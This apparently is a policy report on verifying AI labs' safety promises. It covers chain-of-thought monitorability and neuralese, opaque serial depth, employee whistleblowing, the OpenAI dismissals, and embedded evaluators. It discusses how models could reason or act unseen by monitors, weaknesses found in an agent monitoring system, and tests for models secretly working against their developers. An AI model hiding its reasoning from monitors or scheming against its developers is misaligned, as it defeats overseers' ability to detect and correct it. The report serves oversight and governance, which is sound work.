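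Another participant doubts that anyone can define neuralese or "training against the chain of thought" well enough for a binding rule. Someone else thinks that at least designs with unlimited depth can be defined precisely in mathematical terms. Both could be right, since a written limit on depth would cover those designs but not training against the chain of thought. Combining a rule on design with a commitment to publish monitorability results, as the reply suggests, therefore looks better than doing either alone.

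### What the perplexity data can show

OpenAI's published scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, are indirectly relevant to this norm. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki ties his proposed limits to progress in monitoring. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). So the norm would preserve the present method of monitoring, while Pachocki's limits would restrict models until a better method exists.

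To calculate log perplexity, one takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

log perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% the first time and 12.5% the second, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Raising e to that average gives a perplexity of 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

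The table converts OpenAI's figures in the same way, assuming natural logarithms, which are the usual choice. The probabilities are geometric means.

| Model or range | Log perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
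| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The typical probability rose by only seven percentage points between GPT-4 and the model that solved open problems, and no one could have predicted new mathematics from that rise. Pachocki accepts that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he doesn't know what will appear in the next range either. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, with no particular danger tied to that score.

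The lowest possible score is also unknown. It cannot be zero, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself named. As models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so a limit that seems only slightly too loose might permit much more intelligent models.

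The measurements used a small sample of OpenAI's code, and the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the resulting curve is an artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published scores may not correct for the change. Comparisons between recent models are probably more reliable than comparisons with GPT-4.

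Perplexity can't show whether a company has kept a promise to avoid neuralese, because two models with the same score could differ completely in how much of their reasoning they write down. But it can still serve as a warning, because OpenAI's research links better scores to better reasoning without writing the steps down. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, so monitorability will probably become harder to maintain, even at companies that follow the norm.

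Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the publication and called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on. thezvi urged Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, and noted that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a specific alternative.

### How an outsider could check

Suppose that Alder promises Birch not to build neuralese models. Birch could look for four kinds of evidence.

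The most direct way for companies to show that their models comply is to disclose facts about their design. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed measuring opaque serial depth, which is how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words, and Redwood Research has made the measure more specific. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report this depth as a multiple of the depth of some openly available model. Birch would then learn whether Alder's models could reason at length without putting it into words, but not how Alder had built them.

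Pachocki's "factor of two" was such a disclosure, but it covered only one model, and he gave no method or outside verification. A company could also be truthful about the models it sells while developing a deeper one in private. Redwood Research therefore proposes that the reports cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Some ways for AI agents to share internal numbers with each other would add little to the measured depth, so the proposal asks companies to describe such communication separately.

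An evaluator with access to training records could find the other kind of breach, even an accidental one, by checking whether a grader saw the chain of thought and rewarded the model for how it looked. But the company would know better than the evaluator whether the records were complete. The records might also be inconclusive, since OpenAI found that training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning even when nobody has graded that reasoning.

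Companies can also publish measurements of how well their models control their chains of thought. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a free set of more than 14,000 tasks that test this, for example by telling a model to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. When OpenAI began reporting scores in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions 0.3% of the time in chains of thought of 10,000 characters. Across more than 13 models from several developers, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%.

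A sudden rise in this score would be a reason to ask what had changed. A low score is less informative, because a model that is bad at following such instructions might still leave out things that matter. The results also do not carry over well from one generation of models to the next. The March study found that one form of reinforcement learning cut control by more than a factor of ten, but by November OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning could increase it. A company that runs its own tests can also publish the results for only some models.

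Outsiders could check more if companies published the chains of thought, but the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend this. It fears that companies would come under pressure to clean up the reasoning for the public, which would destroy what the norm is meant to protect. The concern is reasonable, but it also gives a company with something to hide an excuse not to publish. Redwood Research's proposal would avoid the problem by letting outside experts see the unedited test results, run their own experiments and publish their findings without the trade secrets.

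The last kind of evidence is staff testimony. Redwood Research thinks that interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements to the outside verifier, could be enough to confirm a company's figures without anyone outside seeing the designs. Staff can also reveal unreported projects, and an anonymous source, rather than OpenAI, first told the public about Astra's recurrent depth. But a company can restrict knowledge of a project to a small team, as the Soviet Union did with its weapons programme, and employees who fear dismissal may keep quiet.

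Birch would learn much more from testimony and disclosure together than from either alone. A published depth figure is a definite statement that employees can recognise if it is false, and the chance that they might speak up makes it riskier for a company to publish a false one.

### What restraint would cost

Recurrent depth gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Reasoning entirely in words is slow, and a company that gives up the alternatives may end up with models that are less capable or more expensive to run. If Alder spends $2 billion a year on running its models and a neuralese design would cut that by 20%, forgoing the design costs it $400 million a year. Birch, which has promised nothing, could use the saving to undercut Alder's prices. Customers would then move to models whose reasoning nobody can read, and Alder's restraint would have done little for safety.

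But readable reasoning also benefits the company itself. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the arguments it relies on to show that its systems are safe enough. A developer that lost monitorability would need another way to control its agents, and would run a higher risk of another attack like the one on Hugging Face. If Alder valued that protection at $250 million a year, its net gain from cheating (G) would be only $150 million. With $1 billion to lose, it would keep its promise as long as the chance of detection was above 15%, rather than above 40%. Promises to pause have no comparable advantage, since a company that pauses gives up using its model altogether.

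The restriction could also be a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum mentions process supervision, in which developers train a model on its reasoning as well as its results. Research might show that this makes models safer even though it makes their reasoning less reliable as evidence. Researchers may also learn to read a model's internal numbers directly, in which case a ban on neuralese would reduce efficiency for no benefit. Companies could agree in advance what evidence would end the ban and have someone other than the developers judge it. Companies would then risk less by signing, and none could declare the problem solved as soon as its rivals pulled ahead.

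## Employees as a check on company promises

A company that trains an unreadable model in private, or restarts training during a promised pause, needs engineers to do the work and other staff to approve the budget, run the chips and read the test results. The breach stays secret only as long as all of them keep quiet. An internal reporting channel makes their silence less likely by letting staff report a breach to management, a board or a designated official without punishment.

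### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose that Alder secretly breaks its promise to Birch, and that 50 employees know. Each of them reports the breach with a probability of 2%, whatever the others do. Any one employee stays silent with a probability of 98%, and all 50 stay silent with a probability of 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The detection probability is therefore

p = 1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

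Alder gains $400 million by cheating and loses $1 billion if caught, so it keeps its promise when p, the chance of getting caught, is above 40%. When p is 64%, cheating costs Alder about $236 million on average. If fear cuts each employee's probability of reporting to 0.5%, p falls to about 22%, and cheating gains Alder about $178 million on average. Alder breaks even when each employee's probability of reporting is close to 1%. A small change in employees' willingness to report can therefore decide whether Alder keeps its promise, even though almost all of them stay silent in all these cases.

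Alder can also lower p by telling fewer people. If each informed employee has a 2% chance of reporting, 26 of them are enough to raise p just above 40%, but ten raise it to only 18%.

Real employees don't decide independently. They have the same managers and hear the same rumours, so one dismissal can frighten all of them. Each may also assume that somebody else will report. Suppose that half the time everyone at Alder is too afraid to report anything, and the rest of the time each employee reports with a probability of 4%. The average is still 2%, but p drops from 64% to about 43%, barely above the threshold. Influence can also lead employees to speak out. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shook Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, and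 he resigned days later with a public warning.

A report also has to reach someone who takes it seriously. If the recipient wrongly dismisses half of all reports, the effective probability per employee falls from 2% to 1%, and p falls to 39.5%, which is slightly too low.

Mistaken reports have the opposite effect. An engineer who sees a large training job during a pause may not know that the company had announced an exception for it. If each of 50 employees at an honest company has a 0.2% chance of making such a mistake, the chance of at least one false report is about 10%. If outsiders punished the company without checking, Alder's threshold would be about 50%, as in the opening example of wrongful punishment. A competent investigation that cleared nine in ten falsely accused companies would bring the threshold back to about 41%. Punishing staff for honest mistakes would reduce false reports,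 but it would also discourage true ones, because an employee who sees only part of a project can rarely be certain.

### What a working channel needs

A channel that staff would use has five parts:

- a recipient who has the power to act and was not involved in the breach;
- anonymity for those who want it;
- protection from retaliation, which covers shares and future jobs as well as salary;
- a duty to investigate and to tell the reporter what happened;
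- a route outside the company if the inside route fails.

Anonymity is hard to provide when few people know about the activity being reported. If only five people know about a secret training run, a report about it almost identifies its author, and managers may guess wrong and punish someone else. The other four parts therefore matter more when a company tells fewer people.

A duty to respond to employees' warnings has to require more than a reply. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and that executives had answered that the tests had to move fast so the models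 could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had left the warnings out when it replied to an earlier letter on 31 August. If the account is accurate, the warnings reached the right people, who replied but left the monitoring as it was. A director with no responsibility for the launch date might have decided differently.

Employees' ability to report a breach outside the company matters most when the company as a whole gains from it. Rivals learn nothing from a purely internal reporting channel, just as they learn nothing from the auditors in the White House Accord.

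### The exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. One researcher who refused, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing vested shares (shares he had already earned) worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

The agreements targeted former employees, who are especially useful as a check because they no longer have a job to lose and so should be more willing to speak than their old colleagues. The threat to their shares removed that advantage. Kokotajlo's refusal was also a costly signal. Someone who only wanted attention would be unlikely to risk $2 million for it, so his warnings deserved more weight than if he had risked nothing.

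OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox reported on the agreements. It said it would not take back vested shares, dropped the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law had offered Kokotajlo little help. OpenAI changed course because of bad publicity, so the remedy depended on a journalist finding the story.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms that cover risks and to welcome open criticism. They also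 asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for a promise not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

Companies have since accepted some of the letter's requests. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, which includes an anonymous hotline. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, and provided a way to take complaints about that executive to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. The letter's last request, on taking concerns public, is the most demanding for companies because it would let staff decide when confidentiality ends.

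With a published policy, staff know where to report concerns and have something to quote if the company ignores the policy. But each company wrote its own policy, investigates itself and can change the rules. Outsiders would learn more if companies also published how many reports they received, how long they took to answer them and how many led to a change.

### What the law protects

Laws can make it harder for a company to withdraw a reporting channel. By December 2026, California and the European Union had rules in force that covered AI developers' staff, and a bill was pending in the US Congress.

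California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the law has two levels of protection. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53 itself. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. The law applies only to people with employment contracts under California law.

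SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an engineer who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a violation, and the law protects them whatever their job. SB 53 does not require developers to keep promises made only in a speech or an open letter. If a company pledged to avoid neuralese but left the pledge out of its framework, an ordinary engineer who revealed a secret neuralese model would probably have no protection under SB 53.

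Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee who reports must receive monthly updates on the investigation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries, though Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director whom the report accuses. These rules supply most of the five parts listed above, including the duty to respond, which many voluntary schemes lack.

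Critics think the law protects employees less than it appears to. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, faults late amendments that narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards. One change, listed in a California State Assembly analysis, removed contractors. The law also sets a very high threshold for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who expected an accident to injure 30 people would have to find a legal violation to report the danger safely.

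The European Commission's AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, not only employees. People can send documents anonymously in any EU language, and the office can ask them questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are. This helps investigators catch mistaken reports before acting on them. The office should report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

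At first, confidentiality was the main safeguard for employees who reported breaches of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office began enforcing the Act, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered these reports and forbidden retaliation. The reporting tool is for breaches of the Act, so it would not cover a broken promise to the White House unless that also breached the Act. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California, where the Directive would probably do little to protect their jobs.

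The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a US federal bill, would reach furthest. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They would be protected even if they were wrong, as long as their belief was reasonable. No contract, including an exit agreement like OpenAI's old one, could waive these rights.

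Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) points out that the bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme for securities fraud.

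In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but identify several gaps. The bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could force an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. A company could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The bill leaves out violations of state law, so it would not cover a report that a developer had ignored SB 53. It does not protect employees who go to the press, even if every other route has failed. It also does not mention visas, although some employees could lose their right to live in the country if they lost their jobs. It is unclear whether compensation would include shares that an employee has not yet earned.

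The remedies would change an employee's calculation more than a company's. If Alder wrongly dismissed a researcher who earned $500,000 a year and was then out of work for a year, double pay would come to $1 million, or 0.25% of what Alder gains by cheating. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $400 million, which equals Alder's gain.

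| | SB 53 | EU tool and Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Tool open since November 2025; protection from retaliation since August 2026 | Not passed |
| Who may report | Employees; for risks that break no law, only those with certain safety roles | People with a professional connection to a provider | Current and former employees and contractors |
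| What they may report | Violations of SB 53; catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law; security lapses; poor responses to substantial and specific dangers |
| Who receives the report | The company, the state attorney general or federal authorities | The AI Office | The company, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| Main gaps | Contractors; serious risks below the catastrophic threshold | Promises outside the AI Act; probably most staff in the United States | Violations of state law; outside evaluators' staff; disclosure to the public |

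The bill's prospects are uncertain. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to get the original bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress had not finished the defence bill at the start of December. If neither Grassley's bill nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again.

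### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whose letter on monitorability the previous section described. The case began when OpenAI treated the September article about the design of GPT-6 Astra as a leak and set out to find the source.

The investigators suspected that the three had passed secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt had reason to be in touch with OpenAI's staff because he had drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs with opaque reasoning, and because METR had hired him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni worked on a similar proposal inside OpenAI, and Korbak was the technical contact for the METR investigation.

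In September OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had talked to Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal, set to delete messages after a time. About a week later the company called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It called the matter a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, 2026). The company added that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three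 safety researchers over Signal chats* reported, but gave no details.

The researchers deny that they ever shared confidential information outside the company, and each describes a different explanation from OpenAI:

- Korbak says that the company told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni says that he heard he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says that he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first.
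- Wang says that the reason she heard was repeated access to an executive's email. According to her, she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove that access. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Neither disputes that some of the researchers used Signal with disappearing messages, or that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account in itself, so the public reason for her dismissal is now less clear. The company says it strongly agrees with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

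The first reports in October contained little beyond the two sides' statements. The Journal's later investigation added the leak inquiry, the phones and the Signal chats, and named Greenblatt as the suspected recipient. Greenblatt denies that he gave confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him. These details make OpenAI's suspicion easier to understand. A leak about a model's design had appeared in the press, and employees who knew about such designs had been exchanging disappearing messages with an outsider who campaigned on the same subject. But Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Their use doesn't show whether the chats contained trade secrets, and their deletion removed evidence that might have cleared the researchers.

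OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled, who received it or which rule forbade it. It is also not publicly known who spoke to The Information. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared, why that justified firing them, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. If OpenAI replied, its answers do not seem to be public.

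Two earlier cases are similarly hard to judge. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were not a factor. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove her dismissal was retaliation. A series of disputed cases might show a habit of punishing critics, but it might also partly reflect that safety staff at a closely scrutinized company attract more attention when they leave.

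### Secrets and outside evaluators

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to protect the design of its models, because a rival that learned of a more efficient design could save years of research. A company that could not stop leaks would tell fewer of its own staff about its projects. If ten people knew about a project instead of 50, p in the example would fall from 64% to 18%. Enforcing some confidentiality therefore helps to keep many potential witnesses inside the company.

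But an evaluator needs to know about a model's design to judge whether its reasoning will stay readable. The people who understand the risk best also know the most secrets, so a useful conversation with an evaluator can come close to a leak. OpenAI's staff disagreed about this before the dismissals. Mia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, wanted to be sure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access.

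Anthropic has instructed its staff in writing to share information with METR, except for certain categories, such as model architectures, which it considers too likely to leak. Employees therefore know what they may share, but the exception covers the facts most relevant to a norm against neuralese. A company could narrow the exception by letting staff share measurements such as opaque serial depth.

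The three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on contact with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted by thezvi. Such rules could name someone who must decide doubtful cases quickly. They could also require an approved messaging system that keeps records, which would protect both sides in a dispute. But an employee who believes that managers are misleading an evaluator can hardly say so on a system those managers can read, so the rules would also need a separate, confidential way to report deception.

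None of the three legal schemes fills this gap. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to managers and public authorities, and the EU tool sends reports to the AI Office. They don't cover an employee who tells METR about a danger, because METR is a private organisation. METR's own staff would also lack protection if they reported what they saw at a developer. The federal bill protects people from retaliation by the company that pays them, and Gitau and colleagues note that evaluators often work under unpaid partnerships. The researchers might have had a stronger claim over the concerns they raised inside OpenAI, but they would have had to show that raising them contributed to their dismissal.

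### Why the case matters whichever account is right

On the researchers' account, OpenAI punished people for doing what its promises on outside oversight require, while on its own account it enforced a reasonable rule against staff who broke it. The researchers' colleagues have to decide what to do before they know which account is true.

An OpenAI employee with $2 million in unvested shares who thought that reporting a breach carried a 5% risk of dismissal would face an expected loss of $100,000. If the October cases raise their estimate to 25%, the loss they expect rises to $500,000, even if the new estimate is far too high. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has a stake in the matter and is reporting private conversations, but the fear he describes is what one would expect. Wang worried that employees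 would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

Outsiders should therefore give less weight to silence from OpenAI's staff than they did before October. When employees feel free to speak, the absence of complaints is some evidence that a company is keeping its word. In the example with 50 informed employees, a breach stays hidden 36% of the time when they are fairly confident and 78% when they are frightened, which makes silence much less reassuring. This also hurts honest companies, which lose one of the easiest ways to show that they are honest.

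OpenAI's statement that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns cannot undo the damage, since a company that did dismiss them for this would say the same. thezvi argues that OpenAI needs to send costly or otherwise credible signals instead, and accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. OpenAI could respect those reasons by showing the evidence to an independent reviewer whom the three researchers also accept, and letting the reviewer publish a conclusion. Making that offer would carry very little risk for a company that had good reasons to dismiss the researchers, but a serious risk of exposure for one that had used a pretext.

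## Outside evaluators inside the companies

One independent reviewer could settle a dispute over three dismissals, but checking whether a company keeps its safety promises takes more people and much more time. This is the job of third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety practices. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, developers used to bring evaluators in only when a model was almost ready for release. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 would be there throughout.

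### What an evaluator adds

Developers already publish a lot about their own safety work. Anthropic's reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages. But Amodei conceded in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Suppose Birch thinks there is a 70% chance that Alder is keeping its promise. Alder's own assurance shouldn't change that figure, because a cheat would give it too. Then an evaluator that would expose a breach half the time publishes a clean report. An honest Alder always gets a clean report, and a cheating Alder gets one half the time. Birch should now put the chance that Alder is honest at

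0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 82%

A clean report from an evaluator that would expose nine breaches in ten would raise the figure to 96%. A clean report from one that would expose only one in five would raise it to 74%, so Birch would learn very little from that report.

Four terms of the arrangement decide how often an evaluator exposes a breach: access, independence, funding and freedom to publish. With enough access, it sees the evidence. If it is independent and its funding is secure, it is willing to report what it saw. Even then, the company may be able to stop publication. If the chance of success at each of these three stages is 80%, the detection probability is

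p = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

That is enough to deter Alder, whose threshold is 40%. If Alder can block half of all adverse findings, p falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 32%, and Alder gains $80 million on average by cheating. Because the three chances multiply, a low value for any one of them can make p too low to deter cheating. For example, if Alder could suppress seven findings in ten, p would be at most 30%, even if the evaluator had perfect access and complete independence.

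### Evaluations by permission

OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the evaluators looked at dangers such as scheming and hacking. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, and the model's developer took part in 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. Evaluators need the developer's permission to test a closed model before release or to read its raw reasoning.

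Developers have attached conditions to the access they give evaluators. For example, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let METR use the finished model and a "railfree" version, read the raw chain of thought, and see updated answers to a questionnaire about risks. In exchange, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

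METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It also defended the arrangement as a way to try out evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. That is a fair point about a first attempt, but Birch still couldn't tell from an approved report whether OpenAI had used its right to block conclusions.

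A month earlier, METR had published a broader study of four developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

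This study assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was releasing a product. A test before release misses models that the company never releases. A periodic review would be more likely to catch a company secretly using such a model to speed up its research, if the company had to show the reviewers everything. In this study, the companies chose what to share, and METR could judge only that.

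### Two researchers at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried a more intrusive arrangement. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system.

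OpenAI received the full 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future.

The pilot greatly improved access but made publication more restrictive. That may be a sensible trade for a security review, because a detailed public account of weaknesses would help attackers. But it makes the summary weaker evidence about OpenAI's conduct than readers might expect given the access. One critic raised a similar objection to METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack, refusing to call it independent because OpenAI could redact it, and could also end METR's access or stop its supply of free tokens if it disliked the findings.

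### The September pledges

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei promised evaluators more than either of these arrangements had given them. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The team would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

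In his reply, Altman called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same" (Formosa Deportiva, *We must slow the pace*).

Amodei pointed to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Those supervisors work for a public authority. A bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them, but an AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop admitting them.

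"Employee-like" is also vague. Most employees of a large company see only part of its work, so a developer could give an outsider the access of a junior engineer and claim to have kept its word. Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed a stricter definition. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks all frontier companies to accept five conditions:

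1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on what they find.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
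3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the board directly. The company may redact only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** The company does not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding continues.
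5. **Access.** Evaluators see the same systems, data and premises as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, and can talk frankly to staff one to one. Customers' sensitive data may stay closed to them.

The fifth condition makes the promise much easier to check, because an evaluator can ask which senior employee does comparable work and compare what the two of them can open. The third condition is more open to dispute, because it allows redactions for "public safety" and "intellectual property", and both could cover a great deal.

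Some signatories lead organisations, such as Transluce, that would do this work, so they would gain if companies accepted the letter. But the first condition would cost evaluators money, because it bars them from selling other services to the companies they assess. The letter also cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, and links to METR's study of the four developers and work by Transluce and SecureBio as examples of its early adoption.

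### Two ways to keep the pledge

Anthropic named its first partner on 18 September, the day the letter appeared. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, would lead a team to test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic promised the team access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and speak directly to staff. But Anthropic added that many details were still unsettled, and that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

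OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what each will do. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
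- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to assess the monitoring system again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

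The table compares the two companies' arrangements with the letter's five conditions.

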